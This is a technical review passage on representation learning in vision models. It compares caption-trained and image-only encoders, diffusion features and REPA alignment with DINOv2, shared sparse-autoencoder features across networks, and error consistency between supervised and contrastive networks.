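Captions greatly reduce the number of images and parameters that a network needs. In Fan and colleagues' experiments, the smallest CLIP scored 36.5 on text after two billion images. The largest Web-DINO, seven times its size, was still slightly behind after four billion images but had passed it by eight billion. DINOv3-B, which is the same size as CLIP-B, retrieved none of the 60 capitals, even though it learned by imitating DINOv3-7B. However, captions are also training data, so counting only images overstates CLIP's efficiency.

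The advantage of training on captions persists among the best public models. SigLIP 2, which was trained with captions, scored 62.0 on Fan and colleagues' benchmarks with an encoder of about 400 million parameters. Web-DINO, which was trained on images alone, scored 59.9 with 7 billion parameters and a higher image resolution. SigLIP 2 processed more than five times as many images during training, which probably accounts for some of its lead.

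Naming what an image shows also depends on captions, at least in practice. Web-DINO can't do zero-shot classification as CLIP does, because it has no text encoder. Researchers can add one afterwards by training it to match the frozen image features, but that training uses captions. DINOv3-H is a partial exception. For at least half the classes, the average representation of the class's photographs was closer to the right printed name than to the other 199. That still falls well short of reliably naming a single photograph.

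It is unclear whether captions help a network learn fine categories, such as models of car. The best evidence that they do is the gap Liu and colleagues found on cars, using 10 million images. Fan and colleagues tested their largest networks on ImageNet classification, but not on cars or birds in particular. The gap in reading disappeared with more images, so the gap on cars might too, although a caption that names the car model is a more direct clue than anything in the pixels.

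It may be wrong to call any of these networks language-free, because web images are full of signs, labels and screenshots. Every image in Fan and colleagues' dataset originally came with a caption, and DINOv3 learned mainly from public Instagram posts, many of which probably have text in the picture. If "Germany" and "Berlin" often appear in the same image, a network could learn the connection from the printed words, much as a language model does. Gjølbye and colleagues consider this a possible source of their results but do not resolve the question.

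The objection is a good one against the claim that a network can learn such facts just by looking at objects, but it is weaker against the claim about training objectives. DINOv3's loss would be the same if its training pictures contained no words, yet the network came to represent some of what those words mean. Here the training data and scale seem to matter more than whether the loss uses captions.

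Later training on captions seems to build on what a network has already learned. Gjølbye and colleagues fine-tuned ten image-only networks to match photographs with captions, leaving out every photograph with detected text. With only four pictures per word, DINOv3-H's success at finding synonyms rose from about 2% to 11%, while the other networks hardly changed. About 460,000 captions were enough to strengthen word meanings in DINOv3-H, which already had them, but not to create them in the other networks.

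Retraining DINOv3 on the same number of images, with all writing removed, would test the objection directly. The closest experiment so far is Fan and colleagues' training on ImageNet, where the text score didn't improve with model size. But ImageNet is about 1,500 times smaller than their web dataset, so the lack of writing may not be the only reason.

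## Do image generators learn the same features as image encoders?

Diffusion models learn some of the same features as encoders such as DINOv2, but the resemblance is weak even in the middle layers, where it is strongest. Captions complicate the comparison, as they do with CLIP. Stable Diffusion and other text-to-image generators train on captioned pictures, while most controlled studies use generators trained on ImageNet, with or without class labels. Only the generators trained without captions or labels show which features come from denoising alone.

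### Which layer, and how much noise

An encoder gives a picture one representation per layer. A diffusion model gives a different one for every noise level as well. To read its features, researchers mix a picture $x$ with noise $\epsilon$, for example as

$$x_t=(1-t)\,x+t\,\epsilon$$

Researchers run the network on the mixture, average the activations at a chosen layer over the picture, and train a linear probe on the result.

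As with the photograph of the Labrador, the noise level affects which information helps the network. Suppose every pixel in a region is $+1$ if the region is fur and $-1$ if it is grass. At $t=0.2$, the signal in each pixel has size 0.8 and the noise 0.2, so the network can classify each pixel separately and mostly needs precise edges and texture. At $t=0.8$, the signal is 0.2 and the noise 0.8. Averaging 100 pixels cuts the noise to 0.08 but leaves the signal at 0.2, so the network does much better if it first identifies the region as a whole. Because a single network has to handle both cases, representing object identity as well as fine detail helps it denoise.

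Xiang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Denoising Diffusion Autoencoders are Unified Self-supervised Learners*, looked for the best features across layers and noise levels in generators trained without labels. On CIFAR-10, probe accuracy rose and then fell with both depth and noise, and was highest at low noise. The best features were partway through the second half of the network, which builds the picture back up to full size, rather than in the most compressed layer. There the probe reached 95.9%, comparable to contrastive methods. The best layers had also moved towards the goals of contrastive learning, although the loss didn't include them. Two noisy copies of the same picture had similar features, and the features of different pictures were well spread out.

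On ImageNet, which is harder, *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) reports a linear-probe accuracy of 61.9% for ADM, another generator trained without labels. That is below the 67.7% that Shekhar and colleagues measured for MAE, though the two models have different architectures. Low noise again seems best for fine distinctions. In *Diffusion Representations for Fine-Grained Image Classification* (2026), accuracy at identifying plankton peaked at low noise and dropped sharply at higher levels.

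Diffusion models learn useful features mostly because they are trained to denoise, rather than because they train on a range of noise levels. *Deconstructing Denoising Diffusion Models for Self-Supervised Learning* (2024) reports 64.5% accuracy with many noise levels and 61.5% with just one.

Class information usually decreases before the output. Ji, Martens and Lucey (2026) studied a generator divided into an encoder and a decoder in *Should We Skip Diffusion?*. Within the encoder, probe accuracy fell by 7.8 points from the best block to the output. When they removed the residual connections, which add each block's input to its output, and sent every block's output straight to the decoder, the drop shrank to 1.2 points. In the original design, the last blocks probably lose class information because they must also carry detail that the decoder needs.

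### Predicting the noise or the picture

A diffusion model can be trained to predict the noise $\epsilon$, the clean picture $x$, or the velocity $v=\epsilon-x$. This choice can lead to very different features, even though each prediction can be converted into the others using the noisy input $x_t$. For example, $v=(x_t-x)/t$.

Liang, Kou and colleagues (2026), in *Residual-Stream Burden Shapes Representation Learning in Diffusion Transformers*, trained transformers on raw pixels in 16-by-16 patches. They scored the generated pictures with FID, which compares them with real pictures using a classifier's features (lower is better). The network trained to predict the clean picture scored 10.2, while the one trained to predict velocity scored 139.8. The network that predicted clean pictures also had much stronger class features, as measured by linear probes.

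Their explanation is that a network predicting velocity has to carry the noise through every layer to reproduce it at the end. In a clean patch, 8 of the 768 directions account for 90% of the variance, compared with 668 for velocity. When they gave each token four times as much room to carry information between layers, with almost no extra computation, the FID for velocity fell to 25.4. A single learned connection directly from the input to the output brought it down to 10.0.

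So two objectives can be mathematically equivalent and still produce different features in a network of limited width. This may also explain why Xiang and colleagues found such good features in the middle layers of their networks, which had long connections that let detail bypass those layers.

### How closely generators resemble DINOv2

Yu, Kwak and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Alignment for Generation*, compared DINOv2 with SiT-XL, a 28-layer diffusion transformer trained on ImageNet with class labels. SiT generates a compressed version of a picture, which a separate decoder turns into pixels. They measured similarity with CKNNA, a variant of CKA that counts only close neighbours:

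$$\mathrm{CKNNA}=\frac{A(K,L)}{\sqrt{A(K,K)\,A(L,L)}},\qquad A(K,L)=\sum_{i\neq j}\alpha_{ij}\,\bar K_{ij}\,\bar L_{ij}$$

Here $\bar K_{ij}$ and $\bar L_{ij}$ are the centred similarities between images $i$ and $j$ in the two networks, and $\alpha_{ij}$ is 1 if $j$ is among the $k$ nearest neighbours of $i$ in both networks and 0 otherwise. Shi and colleagues report using $k=10$ and 10,000 images.

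SiT's features were more similar to DINOv2's than MAE's were, but less similar than MoCo-v3's. SiT's similarity to DINOv2 grew with model size and training time but was still low after 7 million training steps. Its linear-probe accuracy was highest at layer 20, where it was still well below DINOv2's accuracy, and fell quickly in later layers.

Yu and colleagues then added a term to the loss that rewards similarity to DINOv2. The method, called REPA, is

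$$L=L_{\text{velocity}}-\lambda\,\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\cos\big(y_n,\ g(h_n)\big)$$

where $y_n$ is DINOv2's representation of patch $n$ in the clean picture, $h_n$ is the generator's representation of the same patch in the noisy one, and $g$ is a small network that engineers discard after training. SiT-XL reached an FID of 7.9 in 400,000 steps with REPA, compared with 8.3 in 7 million steps without it, which is more than 17 times faster. After 4 million steps, the FID with REPA was 5.9.

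Aligning with other encoders also improved generation. With a smaller SiT, FID fell from 18.8 without alignment to 12.5 with MAE as the target and 10.0 with DINOv2. But better features for classification didn't always mean better generation. When Yu and colleagues applied the alignment term at layer 16 instead of layer 8, probe accuracy at the aligned layer rose from 68.1% to 71.1%, while FID worsened from 10.0 to 12.1. They suggest that the generator needs its later layers for fine detail.

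REPA may also change the generator less than one would expect from the loss. *Representation Conditioning for Generation* (2026) reports that the output of $g$ is more similar to DINOv2 than any layer of the generator is. Like SimCLR's projector, $g$ seems to make much of the change needed to reduce the loss.

### Image meaning or spatial structure?

*What matters for Representation Alignment* (Singh, Leng and colleagues, 2025) tested 27 encoders as targets for REPA and found that measures of an encoder's spatial structure predicted the resulting FID far better than its ImageNet accuracy did. The correlations, in absolute value, were about 0.85 to 0.89 for spatial structure and 0.26 for accuracy. One such spatial measure is the average cosine similarity between nearby patches minus the average between distant ones. Yu and colleagues had thought that encoders with better class features made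 better targets.

The encoder of SAM2, a model for outlining objects, had only about 24% accuracy on ImageNet, yet it was a better target for training image generators than PE-Core-G, which had 82.8%. Even SIFT, a hand-designed description of local edges from 1999, improved training. In a more direct test, Singh and colleagues added a growing share of DINOv2's class token to every patch token. Accuracy rose from 70.7% to 78.5%, but image quality, measured by FID, worsened from 19.2 to 25.4 because adding the same vector to every patch makes the patches harder to tell apart.

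They therefore removed part of the patch average from the target and replaced $g$ with a convolution, which preserves spatial relationships better. After 100,000 steps, this improved FID from 32.3 to 18.2 with PE-Core-G and from 19.1 to 17.0 with DINOv2. By 400,000 steps the gain with DINOv2 had shrunk to about 0.2, so when the target is already good, better spatial information mainly speeds up early training. *Beyond Point-Wise Matching* (2026) argues that matching patches one at a time still misses some of the spatial structure, and proposes a loss for that structure.

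Ji, Quiroga-Sandoval and colleagues (2026), in *Supply the Global, Supervise the Local*, separated the two kinds of information inside the loss. If every patch vector has length 1, with $\bar y$ and $\bar h$ the averages over an image and $\tilde y_n$ and $\tilde h_n$ the differences from them, then

$$\frac1N\sum_n y_n^{\top}h_n=\bar y^{\top}\bar h+\frac1N\sum_n\tilde y_n^{\top}\tilde h_n$$

where $h_n$ now stands for the output of $g$. The cross terms vanish because the differences sum to zero. They trained a small SiT for 50,000 steps with either term or both. They also tried giving the generator $\bar y$ as an extra input token. The table shows FID, rounded.

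| Part of DINOv2 in the loss | Without the token | With the token |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | 67 |
| Image average | 84 | 66 |
| Differences between patches | 74 | 48 |
| Both (REPA) | 78 | 47 |

Without the token, the differences between patches account for most of REPA's benefit, and adding the image average to the loss makes the result slightly worse. This agrees with Singh and colleagues. But information about the whole image is very useful as an input. After 400,000 steps, FID was 33.0 for the plain generator, 24.4 with REPA, 16.5 with the token alone and 9.3 with both.

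A very noisy picture reveals little about the whole image beyond its class, so the network can't work out the image average at that stage, even if the loss requires it. The token provides that average. When generating a new picture, though, there is no image to average, so a separate model has to produce the token. That model takes over part of the generator's job, which made the pictures slightly less varied. The work on spatial structure therefore doesn't show that image-level meaning is useless to generators.

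*DiverseDiT* (2026) offers a rival explanation of REPA. It reports that aligning a block makes it less similar to the other blocks, and attributes the improvement to this specialisation. That could be part of the explanation, but it doesn't account for why the spatial structure of the target predicts the result so well.

### Generating an encoder's features

Engineers can also train a diffusion model to generate DINOv2's features directly. Zheng and colleagues introduced the representation autoencoder, which pairs a frozen encoder with a decoder trained separately to turn features into pixels. The diffusion model generates new features, and the decoder converts them into an image. According to *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders* (2026), frozen encoders retain enough low-level detail for good reconstruction. Adding REPA helps even here, so a diffusion model that generates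 an encoder's features still needs to learn useful internal features of its own.

*Where Does Generative Difficulty Reside?* (Plocher, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2026) compares four kinds of output. The generator fills in a picture a few patches at a time, using a small flow network (a close relative of diffusion) for each patch. SD-VAE is the compressed format from Stable Diffusion. Reconstruction error measures how visibly a picture changes when it passes through the encoder and decoder. Guidance exaggerates the effect of the class label during generation.

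| What the model generates | Reconstruction error | FID without guidance | Best FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 features | 0.255 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| SD-VAE | 0.14 | 16.0 | 3.2 |
| MAE features | 0.11 | 28.0 | 12.7 |
| Pixels | – | 43.6 | 8.7 |

MAE's features preserve pictures best but are much harder to generate than DINOv2's. Both encoders produce 768 numbers per patch, so feature size can't explain the difference. But DINOv2 had more training data, and the generator for MAE's features used settings chosen for DINOv2. The MAE scores also seem to come from fewer generated pictures, which makes FID somewhat worse.

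DINOv2 loses its lead with guidance, which helps every option except DINOv2. Images generated from DINOv2 features also covered less of the variety in real images, with a recall of 0.30 compared with 0.51 for guided SD-VAE. Features that discard detail seem to make it easier to learn what a typical dog looks like, but they don't guarantee the best or most varied images.

### Matching parts and recognising shapes

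Generators are good at matching parts of objects between pictures. *Diffusion Models and Representation Learning* (2024) describes DIFT, a method that finds matching points by comparing diffusion features. Earlier layers at high noise gave matches based on meaning, while later layers at low noise captured finer visual detail. This is compatible with the plankton result, since telling similar species apart depends on detail that heavy noise destroys.

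Junyi Zhang and colleagues compared Stable Diffusion with DINOv2 in *A Tale of Two Features* (2023). Stable Diffusion gave smoother matches between images that followed the object's layout but sometimes confused its parts. DINOv2's matches were sparser and more accurate, and combining the two sets of features worked better than using either alone. The two models evidently encode somewhat different things, but we can't attribute the difference to denoising because Stable Diffusion trained on captions and DINOv2 didn't. Leaving out the caption when extracting features doesn't remove the influence of captions on training. Including one can also change the extracted features. *Towards Multimodal Understanding via Stable Diffusion as a Task-Aware Feature Extractor* (2025) reports that strong text guidance made the network's blocks less similar, although ordinary text conditioning changed little.

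A generator can also classify pictures without a probe. For each class $c$, we add noise to the picture, ask the generator to remove it as if the picture belonged to $c$, and choose the class with the smallest error:

$$\hat c=\arg\min_c\ \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\,\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\rVert^2$$

Jaini, Clark and Geirhos tested text-to-image generators as image classifiers in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (2023). On pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin, the generator Imagen classified by shape 99% of the time. People also nearly always classify these pictures by shape, while standard ImageNet classifiers mostly use texture. The generators' errors were also unusually similar to people's.

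Captions and huge datasets could explain some of this. The noise could too, because Jaini and colleagues found that adding diffusion-style noise to an ordinary classifier's training pictures made it rely much more on shape. But Parti, which generates pictures token by token without adding noise, also relied mainly on shape.

*Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier* (2023) makes a fairer comparison, because its generator and classifiers all learned from ImageNet pictures and labels. At a resolution of 256 pixels, the generator scored 77.5% on ImageNet, close to ResNet-101's 77.7%. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 got them wrong, it scored 20.0%, compared with 4.7% for ResNet-101 and 11.9% for a vision transformer. The transformer is the better reference, because ResNet-101 closely resembles the model used to choose the photographs. On ObjectNet,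 which shows objects from odd angles and in unusual places, the generator scored 32.1% and ResNet-101 39.1%. Learning to generate pictures therefore helps with some unfamiliar images but not others.

*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) reports that generative classifiers rely less on misleading cues because they have to model the whole image.

### Slower to learn, or learning something else?

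REPA's results may mean that generators slowly learn the same features as encoders, and that alignment speeds this up. The steady rise in similarity with model size and training fits this interpretation. The speed-up by itself is weaker evidence, because aligning to SIFT features also speeds up training, and it is implausible that diffusion models are slowly converging on SIFT.

The other reading is that generators need a different set of features, which alignment supplements. The fall in probe accuracy after layer 20 supports this. So does the finding that aligning deeper layers makes the generated images worse, which shouldn't happen if the generator were just learning the same features as DINOv2 more slowly. The survey *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (2026) also describes evidence that the external encoder becomes a bottleneck late in training.

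The two objectives need not always conflict. According to *Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026), alignment can suppress fine detail when the two losses pull the parameters in different directions. But Chaojie Ji and colleagues found that the two gradients pointed partly in the same direction in the aligned layers of a small SiT, with an average cosine of about 0.2.

The second reading seems closer to the truth, though the first is partly right about the early and middle layers, where generators slowly learn features that overlap with DINOv2's. The later layers represent detail that an encoder can discard. Most of this evidence comes from generators trained with ImageNet labels, which could account for some of the overlap. The comparison with DINOv2 would be more convincing if it were repeated with a large generator trained on the same pictures as DINOv2, without labels or captions.

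## Do networks trained on different objectives share individual features?

The comparisons between generators and DINOv2 mostly rely on scores for whole layers, which can't show whether two networks share a particular feature, such as a detector for dogs' noses. A score can be high even when each network lacks a feature the other has. For example, if two networks share one feature with variance 10, and each also has an unrelated feature of its own with variance 1, their CKA is 100/101, or about 0.99.

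A low score can hide features that both networks have. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, study networks that encode more features than they have units, by giving the features overlapping directions. If $z$ lists the features and the matrix $A$ assigns them to units, the activations are $y=Az$. For uncorrelated features of equal variance, the CKA between networks $a$ and $b$ is approximately

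$$\frac{\mathrm{tr}(G_aG_b)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(G_a^2)\,\mathrm{tr}(G_b^2)}},\qquad G=A^{\top}A$$

so it depends on how each network arranges its features as well as on which ones it has. If both networks pack the same $n$ features into $m$ units in random, unrelated arrangements, the score is about $m/(m+n)$. With 900 features in 100 units, that is 0.10. Two networks with 450 units each, which have only half of their 900 features in common, would score about 0.17.

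The effect seems to occur in real networks, even though they probably don't arrange their features at random. When Liu, Issa and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to separate the features of DINO and CLIP, the two models' features looked more alike than their raw activations did. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) reports comparable increases in similarity for other vision networks.

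### Matching single units

The simplest way to look for shared features is to match units. In *Rosetta Neurons* (2023), Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues compared five image encoders (a supervised ResNet-50, two DINO networks, MAE and CLIP) with three generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older kind of image generator. They generated 1,600 pictures with a GAN and ran them through the encoders. Each unit produces a map of where in the picture it responds. They resized the maps to match and correlated every unit in the GAN with every unit in each encoder, across all pictures and positions. They kept a pair only if each unit was among the other's five closest matches. They counted a GAN unit as shared if it had a match in all five encoders, and grouped near-duplicates into one concept.

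About 50 concepts typically remained. For pictures of tench, a fish that anglers often hold up for the camera, these included the fish, the angler's head, hand and shirt, as well as contours, shading and skin tone. Other shared units responded to the colour red or to animals' noses and ears. Fifty is a small number for networks with tens of thousands of units, though requiring a match in every encoder is a strict criterion.

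The method has two weaknesses. Because it sets no minimum correlation, a unit's closest match may still be a poor one. Units can also correlate because they respond to things that usually occur together. One matched pair, a unit in a GAN and a unit in a DINO network, seemed to detect dogs' tongues, but when a dog's tongue wasn't visible, both units still responded where it would have been.

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) address the first weakness with controls in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*. They matched units in OpenCLIP (an open reproduction of CLIP), DINOv2 and the masked autoencoder Pixio with units in diffusion models, where the earlier method had failed. They used diffusion models that need only one denoising step, and kept a pair only if each unit was the other's best match. Untrained networks produced very few matches, and the number didn't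 grow steadily with network size. In trained networks, it grew as $x^{\alpha}$, where $x$ is the number of units and $\alpha$ is between 0.5 and 0.7. At $\alpha=0.6$, a network with 15 times as many units has about five times as many matches, so the share of units with a match falls to about a third of what it was.

DINOv3 was an exception and showed no clear trend. Dravid and colleagues suspect that the cause is the constraint that keeps its features close to those from earlier in training. If so, a change in the objective can alter which features have their own unit, even when the network still encodes them. Both studies of vision models match a generator with encoders, so neither has a baseline of networks trained on the same objective to show how many matches are lost when the objectives differ.

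### One dictionary for three networks

Matching units misses any feature that a network spreads over many of them. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, instead trained a single dictionary of 6,144 features on the final patch tokens of DINOv2, SigLIP and a supervised vision transformer. At each training step, the program picks one model $i$ at random and encodes its activations $A^{(i)}$ as a sparse code, in which only the $K$ largest entries are kept:

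$$Z=\mathrm{TopK}\big(W^{(i)}(A^{(i)}-b^{(i)})\big)$$

It then uses this code to reconstruct all three models' activations for the same pictures, each with its own decoder $D^{(j)}$:

$$L=\sum_j\lVert A^{(j)}-Z D^{(j)}\rVert_F$$

Finally, it updates model $i$'s encoder and decoder. Entry 500 of the code can therefore correspond to a different direction in each model, but the loss encourages it to mean the same thing in all three.

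To find out which features the models share, Thasarathan and colleagues counted how often each feature fired (rose above a threshold) in each model. If $p_i$ is model $i$'s share of a feature's firings, the firing entropy is

$$-\frac{1}{\log 3}\sum_i p_i\log p_i$$

A feature scores 1 if it fires equally often in all three models, 0.63 if it fires equally often in only two, and 0 if it fires in only one. Scores peaked near 1, with over 1,000 features there. Another group scored near 0.6, and few features scored below 0.2.

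A feature can fire equally often in all three models but on different patches. Thasarathan and colleagues therefore measured the share of each feature's firings in a given model that fell on patches where it fired in all three. The average was 34% for SigLIP, 33% for the supervised transformer and 27% for DINOv2. For the roughly 100 features that contributed most to reconstruction, the share was 50 to 80%. They conclude that the most important features are also the most widely shared, based on a correlation of 0.63 between a feature's importance and its number of joint firings. Some of that correlation is automatic, because a feature that fires often tends to have both higher importance and more joint firings.

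The few features specific to one model are easy to relate to its objective. Some found only in DINOv2 responded to lines running towards a vanishing point, tilted views, or the top faces of boxes. SigLIP had a feature that responded to both star shapes and the printed word "star", much like CLIP's multimodal units. But the three models also had different training data, which could explain some of these features.

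### Dictionaries that change from run to run

Thasarathan and colleagues also trained a separate dictionary on each model and paired its features with those of the joint dictionary, counting a pair as a match when its cosine similarity was above 0.5. Only 38% of the joint features had a match in the supervised transformer's dictionary, 26% in DINOv2's and 23% in SigLIP's. Joint training may find shared features that separate training misses, or it may create some of them.

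These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how well two dictionaries for the same model would agree. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compared dictionaries of 131,000 features trained on the same layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting point. Only 30% of the features were shared between runs. This figure isn't directly comparable with those from the vision experiment, which used different models and dictionary sizes, but it shows that low overlap doesn't necessarily mean two networks have different features.

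Repeated runs on each model can separate stable features, which recur across runs, from unstable ones. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that the stable features carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Different runs often find the same small subspace for the unstable features but divide it up differently, so these features aren't just noise. In a plane, for example, one run might choose directions at 0 and 90 degrees and another at 45 and 135. Researchers comparing objectives should therefore start with the stable features, then compare the subspaces spanned by the unstable ones.

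### Sharing imposed by the method

A joint dictionary can also make models look more alike than they are. The clearest evidence comes from *SPARC* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2025), which trained one dictionary on a DINO encoder and on CLIP's image and text encoders. The method adds up the three encoders' scores for each feature and lets only the features with the highest totals fire, so the same features fire in every encoder. The loss also rewards reconstructing one encoder's activations from another's code. To measure agreement, *SPARC* compared the labels of the 50 test examples that most activated a feature in each encoder, with a score of 1 meaning identical label counts.

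| Choice of active features | Reward for reconstructing other models | Label agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | Yes | 0.80 |
| Joint | No | 0.73 |
| Separate for each model | Yes | 0.26 |
| Separate for each model | No | 0.17 |

Universal Sparse Autoencoders scored 0.22 on the same test. Joint selection raises agreement from 0.17 to 0.73 without changing the loss. But a feature can then fire in DINO only when the combined scores select it, so the selection method itself produces some of the agreement.

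*Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (Zhu and Luo, 2026) gives each model a private dictionary as well as one shared by all the models. For a supervised transformer, SigLIP and DINOv2, the two dictionaries together explained 60% of the variance, and the shared one alone explained 54%. The loss explicitly rewards reconstructing as much as possible from the shared dictionary and activating the same entries across models, so these figures don't show that nine tenths of what the models encode is common to all of them.

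*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) controlled for joint selection by selecting each model's active features from that model alone. It tested four language models with about a billion parameters each (Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3). SPARC's method, trained on these models, explained 73% of the variance with joint selection but only 61% with separate selection. SharedSAE's own method, which selects features using a single random model in half of the training steps, explained 80% either way. With separate selection, a typical feature's activations in two models had a correlation of about 0.79, far higher than for separately trained dictionaries matched afterwards.

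This is good evidence that a joint dictionary can find features that each model activates on its own. But all four models were trained to predict the next token, so it isn't evidence about the effect of training objectives. The loss also still trains the encoders to agree. A joint dictionary for one trained and one untrained network would show how much agreement the loss can produce by itself.

### Same feature, different use

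Even if a feature responds to the same inputs in two networks, only one of the networks may rely on it. Thasarathan and colleagues measured a feature's importance by how much it contributes to reconstructing a network's activations, which doesn't show whether the network relies on the feature. Removing the feature from each network and comparing the effects would test this directly.

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, developed such a measure for checkpoints of one language model, using a joint dictionary called a crosscoder. They estimated how much setting a feature to zero would change the model's preference for a correct verb form over a wrong one. With $E_1$ and $E_2$ the effects in two checkpoints, the score is

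$$\frac{|E_2|}{|E_1|+|E_2|}$$

A score of 0.5 means the feature matters equally in both checkpoints. With three checkpoints, the measure gives each one's share of the feature's total effect. In Pythia, a feature that detected the singular noun "woman" had 55% of its effect after a billion training tokens, 10% after 4 billion and 34% after 286 billion. So how much a network uses a feature can change a great deal even within one training run. Networks with different objectives have different outputs, so applying this measure to them would require a common task, such as a linear probe for the same classes.

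SharedSAE's results also suggest that models use features with similar meanings in only partly similar ways. Ognev and colleagues scored features by how they relate to the models' inputs and how they affect the outputs. Across pairs of models, these scores had average correlations of 0.52 and 0.48, respectively. Steering with the same feature pushed all four models towards the same concept, but some features that reliably detected a particular word had no steering effect.

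### Reusing a catalogue of features

A dictionary made for one network can't be applied directly to another, because the same feature has a different direction in each. The list of features and their descriptions can carry over once engineers have trained a new encoder and decoder for the second network. Ognev and colleagues trained a dictionary on three of their language models, froze it and attached a fourth. With features selected using only that model, the shared dictionary explained 97 to 98% as much variance as one made specially for it. For Hunyuan-1.8B, from an unrelated laboratory, the shared dictionary did as well as the model's own.

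Even with good reconstruction, a new encoder could change the meaning of an old entry, so its old description may no longer apply. For six features examined closely, activations in the newly attached models correlated with those in the original models at 0.64 to 0.99. A bigger limitation is that only 17% of features had a shared description that identified them clearly in at least one model, although those descriptions usually worked in the other models too.

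*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) translates each language model's activations into a common space, then trains a single dictionary on four models. For the same text, any two of these models shared about 24 of their 32 active features. The overlap was just as high with OLMo, a model left out of the dictionary's training.

The evidence for reuse across objectives is weaker. With SPARC's joint dictionary, an object's name could be used to locate it in DINO's features, although DINO had no captions in training. The overlap with the objects' true outlines was 0.143, compared with 0.157 for CLIP's own image-text similarity. But that dictionary was trained on both models from the start. When Zhu and Luo applied their shared dictionary to CLIP, which it had not been trained on, it explained about half of the variance. But the dictionary's training had included SigLIP, which also learns from captions,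 so CLIP's kind of objective was not new to it. A harder test would be to attach a masked autoencoder to the same dictionary, or to attach CLIP to a dictionary built only from image-trained networks, which might well have no entry that covers both a star and the word "star".

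## Do vision models trained on different objectives make the same mistakes?

Convolutional networks trained on ImageNet make many of the same mistakes whether they learned from labels or from a contrastive loss. Networks that learned from captions make noticeably different mistakes, but they also learned from different pictures. Comparing mistakes is useful because they depend on both the features a network has and the ones it relies on. If two networks misclassify different pictures, they must differ in how they reach their answers.

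### Measuring shared mistakes

The obvious measure is how often two networks are both right or both wrong. This raw agreement is misleading because it is high for any two accurate networks, even if their mistakes are unrelated. Suppose two networks each get 80% of pictures right. If their mistakes are independent, both are right on 64% of pictures and both are wrong on 4%, so they agree 68% of the time by chance. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, proposed a measure called error consistency, which corrects for this. It applies Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two raters, to whether each answer was right:

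$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}},\qquad c_{\text{exp}}=p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two accuracies. If two networks with 80% accuracy agree on 84% of pictures, kappa is $(0.84-0.68)/(1-0.68)=0.5$. Both then fail on 12% of pictures, three times the 4% expected by chance. By contrast, two networks with 95% accuracy that agree on 90% of pictures have a slightly negative kappa, because chance agreement is 90.5%.

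*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) gives kappa a more concrete meaning. If two networks are equally accurate, kappa is the share of pictures on which one would have to copy the other's answer, while answering independently on the rest, to produce their observed agreement. In the example, a kappa of 0.5 means copying on half the pictures, which gives $0.5\times100\%+0.5\times68\%=84\%$ agreement.

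Kappa can't reach 1 when two networks differ in accuracy. A network with 95% accuracy and one with 60% can't score above about 0.15, even if the weaker network fails on every picture that the stronger one gets wrong. Kappa also doesn't depend on which wrong answer a network gives, so calling a cat a dog and calling it a knife count as the same mistake.

### Contrastive and supervised networks err alike

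Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2020), in *On the Surprising Similarities Between Supervised and Self-Supervised Models*, compared eight contrastive networks, including MoCo and three sizes of SimCLR, with 24 supervised convolutional networks. They used 15 datasets of altered pictures, with about 130,000 human responses. They compared mistakes on individual pictures in three of the datasets: line drawings, silhouettes, and pictures that give one object the texture of another. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was as high between contrastive and supervised networks as within either group. People agreed with one another at an average kappa of 0.32, but neither kind of network made mistakes like people's.

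Under heavy noise, supervised and contrastive networks both tended to give one answer whatever the picture showed. For a supervised ResNet-50 that answer was "knife", and for three of the contrastive networks it was "clock". People spread their wrong answers roughly evenly over the categories.

SimCLR was much more robust to noise and low contrast than the other contrastive networks. A follow-up, *Partial Success in Closing the Gap Between Human and Machine Vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021), found that supervised networks trained with SimCLR's augmentations were just as robust. SimCLR's advantage therefore came from its augmentations rather than its contrastive loss.

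This is good evidence that contrastive and supervised ResNets make similar mistakes, but it doesn't cover masked-image modelling. The contrastive networks also needed a classifier trained on ImageNet labels to categorize images, and that training may have made their mistakes more like those of supervised networks.

The training images could also explain much of the similarity. In the 2021 study, Geirhos and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with three other supervised networks. One was a ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet, in which the style of a painting replaces each image's texture. The table shows kappa on five datasets.

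| Compared with ResNet-50 | Sketches | Painted styles | Line drawings | Silhouettes | Conflicting texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, an older convolutional network | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Small vision transformer | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.27 |

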